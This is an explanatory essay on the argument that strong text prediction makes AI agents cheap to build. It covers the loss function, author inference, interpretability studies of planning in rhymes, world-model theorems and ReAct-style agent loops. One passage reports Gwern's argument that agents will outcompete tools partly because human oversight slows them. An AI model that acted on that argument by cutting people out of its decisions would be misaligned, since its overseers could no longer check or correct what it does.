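# The argument that strong text prediction makes AI agents cheap to build

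## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such programs. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers and bloggers pointed out that these programs could write out, step by step, the behaviour of someone pursuing a goal, even though nobody had built them to pursue goals.

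Together, their remarks make an argument. Much human writing records people wanting things and trying to get them, so a program that predicts such writing very well has probably learned much about how people plan and act. If someone shows it a few examples and adds a short program that carries out whatever it writes, the resulting system will pursue a goal. If that is right, AI agents take little extra work to build once good text prediction exists. It would then be hard to limit a powerful predictor to answering questions, and capable agents should appear soon after capable predictors.

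### Predictors, prompts and training

Models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives a probability for each possible next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. A next-token predictor is a model trained to give these probabilities. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and an automatic procedure then slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous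 amount of text.

To turn the model's probabilities into text, a separate piece of software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. (Some users skip the randomness and always take the most likely token.) The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) stresses in *Simulators* that people choose to do this sampling and appending, and that the network does not do it by itself. Even writing a limerick therefore requires a program that runs the predictor in a loop. The loop that makes an agent differs mainly in that it also adds information from outside the text.

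A prompt is the text a model starts from. A base model is a next-token predictor that has been pretrained on text but not trained further. It can be awkward to prompt because it continues documents rather than following instructions. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that language models in early 2022 did badly when simply told to write a poem about trees. He also repeats a story about a user who got a dumb answer to a question, then got a smart one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model had the knowledge both times, but the second prompt made a different sort of text likely. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it already has, not teaching it a new one.

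Exemplars do the same job more reliably. An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt that shows the model what kind of text should follow. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a 2021 prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Given this prompt, a base model continues the pattern and works as a rudimentary assistant, without any change to its parameters.

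Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions whose results score well. All commercial assistants have gone through a lot of post-training, which makes it harder to tell which of their abilities come from prediction alone.

### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of "AI agent". *The AI Agent Index* (2025) instead uses a set of properties, including that a system can reach a goal without exact instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, and acts as if it were pursuing an objective. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers tend to require less for agency than people who study human action do. In this less demanding, behavioural sense, agency means choosing and carrying out several steps towards a goal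 while adjusting to what happens. A system can do that without being conscious or keeping any goal from one context to the next.

Some writers make a lasting goal part of the concept. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal-directedness as resting on an arbitrary choice of what to value, which requires a persistent state to keep track of the choice. By that standard, a chess program is goal-directed but a model of human text is not. This is a reasonable use of the word, but the argument uses the behavioural sense. Readers who have the stronger sense in mind will think the argument is false, since a text predictor has no lasting goal. If they slide from the behavioural sense into the stronger one, they will wrongly think the argument proves that text predictors have hidden goals.

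A thermostat shows how the two senses differ. It has something like a lasting goal, since its target stays the same whatever the weather, but it has almost no agency under the behavioural definition, since it never has to choose more than one step. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) tests it against four conditions (a boundary, being the source of its own actions, a goal, and adapting its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal) and concludes that whether it meets them depends on where an observer draws the boundary and what the observer takes the goal to be. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

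A chess engine that plays its own moves has both, since it looks several moves ahead, responds to its opponent, and prefers winning to losing in every game. Goals can be the best way to describe a system even when it doesn't look ahead. *Agents and Devices* gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program for the board game go. The network plays at a high level without any search. A mechanical account of it would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

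A simulated agent is a character or author whose behaviour a model predicts, as distinct from the model itself. Captain Ahab is a similar case in a novel. He sets a course, wins over his crew and changes his plans on news of the whale, so within the book he has as much agency as anyone. But Melville didn't share Ahab's obsession with the whale, which exists only in the book. A predictor that writes such a character is in roughly Melville's position. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David has been after the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The scheming belongs to David, the simulated agent. janus notes that such agents can vanish when the scene changes, and that the network could equally well simulate an agent with the opposite goals.

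Ahab's harpoon can't hurt anyone outside *Moby-Dick*, but a simulated agent's actions can affect the world, depending on what people connect to the predictor.

### Tools and agents before language models

The older debate assumed that someone would have to decide to build an agent. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that developers build "tools" instead. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two stages, and that tool AI should be the default picture of advanced AI. The essayist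 Gwern replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents trained by RL would outcompete tools, partly because human oversight is slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest can at most double its speed. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study and how long to compute learns more from the same resources. The essay includes a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can learn to limit itself to communicating when other actions are unhelpful. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do this, and does not cover the cost of training it.

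Training agents with RL looked difficult. Gwern calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. In the 2010s, people expected agency to come from RL. Janus sums up the assumption as "RL creates agents, and RL seemed to be the way to AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler complained that studies of superintelligence typically started from a rational agent maximising a utility function. RL's practical record was mixed. Shunyu Yao, who later worked on language agents, recounts in *The Second Half* (2025) that OpenAI set out to turn computers and the internet into a kind of game and solve it with RL. It did very well at the video game Dota and at controlling robotic hands, but it never came close to solving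 web navigation, and an agent trained in one domain was no use in another. Yao concludes that the agents lacked general knowledge of the world, which turned out to come from pretraining on text.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in the years around 2022 states the whole argument. It has to be assembled from people with rather different purposes.

1. **Predicting human text well requires modelling goals and plans.** Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, holds that once a model has mastered grammar, it can only keep improving by modelling the world and the people in it. Andreas, in December 2022, defends a more careful version, on which models sometimes infer partial and approximate beliefs, desires and intentions.
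2. **A prompt can call that competence up.** janus, in September 2022, holds that prompts can make a GPT model behave in goal-directed ways even though the model as a whole pursues no goal.
3. **A simple loop turns the output into action.** A loop is a program that runs the model's output as an action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tells a story, published in April of that year, in which a predictor with no wants writes such a program itself. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built a working version in October, with exemplars, and so support premise 2 as well.
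4. **Competence at single steps carries over to long tasks.** Gao's design depends on this, since it breaks a large action into smaller and smaller ones, and so does Veedrac's story, in which a model capable of about ten seconds of coherent thought ends up running a vast project.

Two conclusions follow:

- **Conclusion 1:** agency adds little to the cost of a strong predictor.
- **Conclusion 2:** capable agents follow strong predictors quickly.

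The argument probably depends most on the fourth premise. Without it, the other three still yield an agent, but one suited only to tasks of a few steps. The second premise can also be false when the first is true, if a model has learned how people plan but no prompt reliably gets it to plan that way. That would leave an agency overhang, a gap between what a model knows and how well it plans and acts, which better training or a better loop might close quickly.

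Gao and Andreas were more cautious than the list of premises suggests. Gao called his proposal more of a thought experiment than something about to happen, and said that GPT-3, the leading model of the day, was not good enough at modelling the world. Andreas offered text-trained models as a starting point for systems that act on explicit goals. By contrast, The Minus One's *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven* (2022) described models that choose actions as a near-term prospect.

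### Four meanings of "cheap"

Conclusion 1 compares the extra resources needed for agency with those already spent on the predictor. People who argue about this often mean different resources by "cost".

"Cheap" could refer to data, meaning that the model needs few examples of acting on top of ordinary text. In early experiments on a text-based game and a simulated shopping site, Yao and colleagues' agent needed only one or two examples to beat systems that had learned from between 1,000 and 100,000 training tasks. Yao's earlier attempt, which trained the much weaker GPT-2 on text games, had needed millions of reinforcement learning steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not transfer to new ones.

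*Compute* covers the computing power for any further training and for running the agent afterwards. Gao's design needs no further training if prompting works well enough, but it takes a lot of compute to run. It prompts the model to list possible actions, predicts what would follow from each, and searches the resulting tree for the best sequence. With five options at each step and four steps of foresight, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences. A good search samples only some of them, but it still calls the model many times before the agent acts.

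*Engineering* means human work and know-how. According to Yao's lecture slides in *Language Agents*, one type of older agent needed millions of lines of expert-written rules, and another needed millions of training iterations run by RL experts. The script in Veedrac's story has fewer than ten lines. According to *On AutoGPT*, a venture capitalist who did not code had the idea for a simple agent in 2023 and got GPT-4 to write the program.

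Finally, *time* is the delay between a strong predictor and a capable agent. The Decoder traces ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, back to the company's RL projects of 2016 and 2017. A member of the team said that its computer-using part had the codename "World of Bits 2", after the 2017 project. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020, the delay was about five years.

These can vary independently. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarized by heise online (2026) in *AI Safety Report 2026*, finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. If that is also true of agency, the loop may still be a few lines long while the training that makes it work takes a great deal of data and compute. A rich company could buy all that training at once and have its agent within months, so agency would be expensive but arrive quickly. A method could also need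 very few resources but go untried for years because nobody thinks of it. Conclusion 1 is about data, compute and engineering, and conclusion 2 is about time. An agent that somebody put together in an afternoon is therefore weak evidence about when good ones will arrive, and a very expensive training run doesn't prove that they will be late.

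## Why predicting human text would require modelling goals and plans

The first premise is about what training rewards. It holds if, past some point, a model can keep lowering its average penalty on real text only by getting better at predicting what people want and how they try to get it.

### What the penalty measures

Call the true distribution of human text p and the model's distribution q. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their negative logarithms add up, and the penalty for a whole passage x is −log₂ q(x). The expected loss averages this over all passages, weighting each by how often it really occurs:

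L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable it remains even to someone who knows p exactly. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For example, a source that writes "heads" three times in four and "tails" otherwise has an entropy of 0.81 bits per word. A predictor that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit per word, and training can reduce that by at most 0.19 bits.

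People's goals affect what they write, and so affect p, the distribution of human text. Someone seeking a job writes a different letter from someone who is just saying hello, and a model that misses the difference has a divergence above zero. It follows mathematically that a perfect predictor would have to capture every such difference, but this implies little about an imperfect predictor. Developers also can't tell from a model's loss how much divergence is left, because the loss is the sum of the divergence and the entropy of human text, and nobody knows that entropy exactly.

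In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, Gao argues that a model with good grammar can improve only by modelling people and the world. This is a claim about imperfect models, and it rests on how the loss is weighted. Grammar and spelling affect the loss much more than meaning and logical consistency do, so they are the easy gains. Gao illustrates this with the gap between random text and perfect prediction. A Markov chain, which picks each word from only the last few, closes half of the gap. Grammar closes half of what remains, staying on topic closes half of what is left after that, and logical consistency halves the gap once more. The fractions are only illustrative, but with them a model that had managed all four steps would still have a sixteenth of the gap to close.

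These late improvements are tiny when measured in bits. Gao estimates that if it takes N samples of L tokens to get one good one, the model is about log₂(N)/L bits per token short of producing that quality routinely. For the best of four 200-token samples, that is 0.01 bits per token. A reader would easily notice the difference between a typical sample and the best of four, but it barely affects the loss.

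Gao called the idea that larger models will model the world better his "biggest and most likely to be wrong assumption". He thought models would probably get close to the entropy of text, since loss kept falling as they grew, but he said nobody knows how close is close enough. We can't work this out from the formula, because it describes where training leads in the limit, not where any real model stops.

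### Hidden authors

The loss makes no mention of authors, but text has them. If a stands for the unknown author of a document, then

p(next token | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) × p(next token | text so far, a)

The first factor is a guess about who is writing, which Bayes' rule updates with every token. The second is a prediction of how that author would continue the text.

Suppose there are three equally common types of author. Some state only facts from list A, some only facts from list B, and some pick from both at random. The lists are equally long and have nothing in common, and authors may repeat themselves. A document opens with two A-facts. An A-author was certain to write two A-facts, a B-author couldn't have, and a mixed author does so a quarter of the time. The probability of an A-author is therefore 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the mixed author. The next fact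 is an A-fact with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the expected loss for predicting which list it comes from is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A predictor that ignores authorship gives each list a probability of 1/2, since A-facts and B-facts are equally common overall, so its loss is 1 bit. Both predictors have the same additional loss from guessing which fact on the list comes next. After five A-facts, the better predictor's loss falls to about 0.11 bits. A single B-fact then raises it back to 1 bit, because only a mixed author could have written both kinds.

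Inferring the author therefore helps prediction, but a predictor could do this by counting A-facts and B-facts, without containing anything most people would call a model of a person. Describing the text in terms of a hidden author is partly a choice. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having a hidden context that sets its word probabilities, but notes that one could instead assume that a word such as "bar" stays relevant to prediction long after it appears. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network contains something that works like an author.

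Andreas ran an experiment with much the same three types of author. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without labelling them by author, and trained a small recurrent network on them. Such a network carries a hidden state from one token to the next. Of the documents the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and 36% with neither alone. A perfect copy of the process would give about a third each. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the lists don't overlap, that is about the best score possible, because a mixed author draws its first five propositions from a single list in one document out of 16, and those documents can't yet be told apart from an A-author's or a B-author's. The hidden state also affected the output. When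 Andreas set its starting value to the average for A-type documents, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time and mixed text otherwise.

This shows that next-token training can produce a representation of the author that controls the output, without anyone labelling the authors. It can't show much about goals, because these authors have no goals or plans and the data comes from exactly the kind of mixture the theory assumes.

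### From facts to desires

To bring in goals, Andreas borrows the belief-desire-intention model of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U. The probability of a piece of text is then

p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

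where the sum runs over all combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model's training data contains only U. Still, suppose a sentence sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict how it goes on, a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes that would believe.

Andreas also collects evidence from more realistic models, but the closer this evidence comes to goals, the weaker it is. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer approved of the product. That neuron could sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In 2021 Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, and the model never wrote an instruction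 to pour it out. For desires, Andreas relies on prompts. A prompt that described the answers as coming from a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. The experiment measured this change in behaviour but didn't look inside the model for anything resembling a desire. Andreas says that the experiments reveal only "narrow slices useful for specific tasks".

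### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to about human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, a predictor has to factor each product, though whoever made the page only had to multiply. A predictor also has to guess which nonsense words a person will make up, though the person is free to choose any. And people spend hours on text that a model has to predict with a limited number of computation steps per token.

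Commenters objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting text well enough to pass for an ordinary person is easier than predicting it almost perfectly, and the best possible score is weak evidence of what a particular network can reach. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, which seems right, that greater ability continues to improve performance on the task beyond the human level.

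This point both supports and weakens the first premise. Yudkowsky adds that if the task is so different from being a person, it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way people do. An actress can play a forgetful character, and get every slip right, without being forgetful. Similarly, a system might predict people's plans quite well by a method that is useless for making plans. The prime number example also shows what happens when the process behind a text is too hard to model. The network spreads its probability over many numbers and incurs the penalty, so the factors are effectively noise to it. Most human plans are much easier to model than those factors, but a clever strategy that took someone a month to work out may not be.

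### How weak the pressure might be

Relatively few tokens depend on anyone's plan. Suppose that for one token in a thousand, knowing the plan saves three bits beyond what grammar and topic already save. The average loss falls by 0.003 bits per token, and training will make easier improvements first. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suspect that this is why planning appears mainly in larger models. They also cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's point about "teacher forcing", in which the model always continues the real text during training, never its own. A model that doesn't look ahead may wrongly predict "a" before "accountant", but the training text then supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

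Even if looking ahead improves prediction for only one token in a thousand, a trillion tokens contain a billion such examples, so training still rewards it. Looking ahead also sometimes helps with the very next word. In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers who studied Anthropic's Claude gives the example of a model asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The model needs to have already arrived at "astronomer" to start its answer with "An" rather than "A".

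Another worry is that text records the results of thinking more than the thinking itself. A published recipe, for example, leaves out the versions that failed. Some writing does show people deliberating, such as diaries, worked solutions and forum arguments, and models can learn hidden structure, as they do with grammar. But Andreas points out that models often learn the wrong structure without labels, and that a few dozen labelled examples dramatically improve the learning of grammar. He also notes that a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general imitate standard planning algorithms in one pass, because those algorithms branch into many possibilities and run for as long as the problem requires. The network can write out intermediate steps, but this helps most where the training text contains such steps.

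Shallow cues might also be enough for prediction. A model that has read a thousand detective novels can guess that the inspector will gather the suspects in the library without knowing what the inspector is trying to achieve. Gao would reply that such cues eventually stop helping, since the remaining loss is in situations that no familiar pattern fits. That is true, but a model can be very useful long before it reaches that point. We therefore can't tell from good output alone whether a model plans, and researchers have begun to study models' internal computations.

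### Plans inside the network

Rhyme is a good test of planning, because a poet who starts a line with no rhyme in mind may get stuck at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

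The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their method missed some of these features. The method gives them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. A bigger problem for the first premise is that Haiku, like other commercial models, had been through post-training.

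Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) included base models in *What's the plan?*, a study of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity between first lines ending in one rhyme and first lines ending in another, then added that difference to the activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line the model wrote, and often the words leading up to it. For one model, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also removed the last word from second lines the models had written, hid the first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line was already leading to it. The effects were stronger in larger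 models and in those with post-training, but base models showed them too.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter definition of planning and found less of it. Under their definition, the model must have an internal representation of a coming word that both causes the word to appear and shapes the text before it so that the word fits. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always continued with "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an". Models below that size could often work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In couplets, steering the larger models toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the steered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. In most cases these models began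 the line with little planning and attended back to the first line for the sound they needed only near the end.

Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They could predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal state at the line break, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 67% of the completions switched to the other rhyme, compared with at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break seems to have had almost no effect. Maar and colleagues often got their strongest results by steering at that last word, which may change the sound the model is rhyming with more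 than it changes any plan. Their test with the missing word avoids this problem, and they too found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the replacement test, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

In ordinary text, a simple linear probe of the model's state predicted the token eight positions ahead, roughly the distance to a rhyme, no better than a guess based on word frequencies. A more sophisticated probe might find more, but this result gives little reason to think that models routinely have a plan for the rest of the sentence.

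A probe can predict a model's later tokens from its hidden state even if the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a hidden state might reveal possible continuations. The state may encode general relations in the environment, the model may have computed the consequences of each option, or the researchers' own decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. More than one of these can be true at once.

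The rhyme studies show that training on next tokens can sometimes get a model to choose a word in advance and write towards it. This is planning on a very small scale, but Captain Ahab keeps to his plan for a whole novel, and nobody has found anything like that in a model's hidden states. The planning that researchers have found also looks piecemeal. Maar and colleagues, like Hanna and Ameisen, report different mechanisms for rhyming and for choosing "a" or "an". The argument would be stronger if models had a general planning skill that a prompt could direct at any goal. Planning benchmarks, which bear on the fourth premise, are a better test of plans that a model writes out rather than holds in its hidden states.

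### Why a theorem about agents does not settle it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something that can look like the missing piece. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where each action leads to the next state with some fixed probability P. The agent gets goals made of up to n subgoals that it must reach in order. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who knows which actions the agent takes for which goals can work out each P with an error of at most

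√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 subgoals, its choices reveal the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1. The proof uses a series of goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. The agent will tend to choose the way more likely to succeed, so its choices across enough well-chosen goals narrow down the probability.

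The theorem shows that an agent skilled at reaching goals must have a world model. To get from a good predictor to an agent, we would need the converse, that anything containing a good world model can reach goals. The converse is false, because a program could contain a perfect world model and still choose its actions at random. Richens and colleagues describe planning as a process that takes a world model and a goal and produces a way of acting, so the model is only one of the things planning needs. They also say their proof shows that the agent has a world model, but not that it uses the model to plan.

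A world model in this sense predicts what would happen after any action, including ones that nobody would normally take. Text mostly records actions people had a reason to take. In stories, people usually open umbrellas when it rains, and a model could predict such stories very well without learning that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents whose goals depend only on the next state. Such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover next-token predictors, which also look only one step ahead but don't choose actions to reach goals, so it doesn't show that they need no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment,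 and to agents that manage a narrower range of goals. That brings the result closer to real systems, but the inference is still from being an agent to having a world model.

The theorem could help us infer a world model from an agent's success. If a prompted language model were good at achieving many long goals in a suitable environment, its behaviour would have to contain a model of that environment, however it had been trained. But building an agent takes more than a world model. Gao wrote in 2020 that "a world model alone does not an agent make," which is why his design adds a goal and a search.

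## How examples and a loop turn predictions into actions

A predictor that has learned how people plan still needs a goal and a way to affect the world. According to premises 2 and 3, a well-chosen prompt and a short program can supply both.

### The loop

It can seem puzzling that a model which only writes text could come to act. The missing piece is a program like this:

```
prompt = instructions + exemplars + goal
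repeat up to 50 times:
    output = model(prompt)        # a thought or an action
    result = run(output)          # a thought changes nothing and returns "OK"
    prompt = prompt + output + result
    if the task is over: stop
```

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, give an example from ALFWorld, a text-based game in which the player does household chores by typing commands. The goal is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. In simplified form, the run looks like this:

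| Call | The model's output | The result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: find a spray bottle, pick it up, then take it to the toilet | OK |
| 2 | Thought: cabinets are a likely place, so start with cabinet 1 | OK |
| 3 | Go to cabinet 1 | A cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
| 4 | Go to cabinet 2 | A spray bottle |
| 5 | Thought: that is the object, so the next step is to take it | OK |
| 6 | Take the spray bottle | Done |
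| 7 | Go to the toilet | Done |
| 8 | Put the spray bottle on the toilet | Task complete, so the program stops |

The model produces "go to cabinet 2" because that text is likely to come next, just as it would produce the next line of a story. By the fourth call, the prompt shows that cabinet 1 didn't contain what was needed, and someone who had just looked there would probably look somewhere else. The agent adjusts to what happens because the results are part of the text the model continues.

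Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write the loop as a formula:

rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | c, hₜ)

Here r is a thought, a is an action, and P is the model's probability distribution. The context c contains the instructions, examples and goal. The history hₜ contains every thought, action and result up to step t. Only the history changes between calls, so it is the agent's only memory.

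The program also has to cut the model off at the end of each action, or the model would go on to predict the result as well, making up the cabinet's contents from what such cabinets usually contain. The program needs a rule for stopping too. In ALFWorld the game reports success, while in question-answering tasks the model writes a "finish" action with its answer. A limit on the number of steps is a useful backup, since Yao and colleagues found that their agent often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. On one set of questions they allowed only seven steps, because more steps didn't help.

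### Exemplars as evidence about the author

The loop produces sensible actions only if the model predicts them. A base model is trained on plenty of text by people who lose track of what they are doing, and a prompt that contains only a goal might be the start of a forum post asking for help. Adding examples makes it more likely that the document is a record of someone doing such tasks well.

Suppose that 1% of the authors who might have written a prompt like this are competent, and that a competent author is ten times as likely as any other to write each example. The odds of a competent author start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by ten, so they reach 1,000 to 99 after three examples. The probability of a competent author is about 9% after one example, 50% after two, and 91% after three, so most of the change happens within a few examples.

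Real models seem to follow a similar curve, but more slowly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 yes-or-no questions, with answers that fitted a particular personality, such as a narcissist's. The probability that the model would answer the next question in character rose along an S-shaped curve as they added examples, but each new example added less evidence than the one before. If the strength of the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, three examples would raise the probability in the case above to only 35%, and it would take nine to reach 91%.

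Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, prove a more general version. In their setting, each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes its text, much as an author does. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begin a sentence about Marie Curie. Ordinary biographies don't jump between people like this, so the prompt differs from the training documents. Xie and colleagues show that a model that perfectly matches its training data will still give the best answer after enough examples, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the odd format obscures.

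The proof assumes that the training data already includes the concept. This is the main limit on premise 2, because odds of zero stay at zero however many times they are multiplied by ten. A second limit is that a prompt can only select among behaviours the model can already predict. Examples of this kind improve the model's guess about who is writing, but not its ability to predict what that author would write. Three games by a chess grandmaster may make a grandmaster the most likely author of the fourth, but the model can still play only the moves it can predict.

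But a model can predict behaviours it hasn't read about. In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues swapped the labels on financial news, so that "positive" might mean "negative", and the model learned to use the new labels from the examples. If a model can predict how people follow an unfamiliar rule, it can follow one itself. A prompt can also supply facts the model never learned, for example by including the manual for a new app.

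The agent's actions become part of the prompt, so the evidence about the author keeps changing as the agent works. If the agent makes a blunder that an incompetent author is ten times as likely to make as a competent one, the probability that the author is competent falls from 91% back to 50%, and further blunders become more likely.

### Five routes, and Gao's

Imitating a competent person is only one way to get goal-directed behaviour from a language model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, lists five:

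1. The model imitates an agent. This needs no further training.
2. Someone asks the model which action would have come before a desired outcome. This needs no further training either.
3. The model itself starts to pursue goals in its internal computations, because doing so improves its predictions, and this carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways. This could come from pretraining alone, but nobody can bring it about with a prompt.
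4. Developers use RL to train the model to achieve a goal. This is further training by definition.
5. A program has the model predict the results of many possible actions, then picks the action with the best results. This needs no further training.

Christiano considered the third route much more speculative than the second, fourth and fifth, and had seen no worrying examples of it. The argument that agents are cheap to build doesn't depend on the third route, because the first, second and fifth all turn an ordinary predictor into an agent.

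The problem with the second route is that the model predicts what usually came before an outcome, which may be very different from what is most likely to bring it about. Suppose someone has the model complete the sentence "He was a millionaire by Sunday, because on Friday he had". A good prediction is "bought a lottery ticket", because many people who became rich over a weekend did just that. But buying a lottery ticket is a terrible way to get rich.

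Gao's 2020 recipe takes the fifth route and avoids this problem by prompting the model about results directly. *Building AGI Using Language Models* uses the example goal of having as many paperclips as possible. Gao doubts that a model could name the best action outright, because it would have to consider too many possible outcomes. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo Tree Search to search over actions that the model suggests and estimate how well each first action tends to turn out. During the search, it prompts the model with questions such as how many paperclips the agent would have after spending $100 on the cheapest ones on eBay. Once the program has chosen an action, the model breaks it into steps and translates them into code or keypresses. The model also summarises what has happened so far and drops details that no longer matter, so that the record still fits in the prompt.

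With imitation, the model predicts what somebody would do next, so the agent tends to stay close to what the people in the training text would do. Gao's recipe instead uses the model to predict what would happen and a search to choose the action. The search might find a plan that none of those people would have thought of, so this approach has a better chance of exceeding human ability. But it depends much more on accurate predictions, and Gao expects the model to predict roughly what an average person would.

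Picking the plan with the best predicted outcome also tends to favor plans that the model overestimates. For example, 625 plans might each really produce 100 paperclips, while the model's estimates are typically off by 20 either way. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan will appear to produce about 160 paperclips, and the search will choose it even though it is no better than the others. Imitation is less prone to this error because it doesn't select for extreme predictions. It also takes much less computation, with one call to the model per step.

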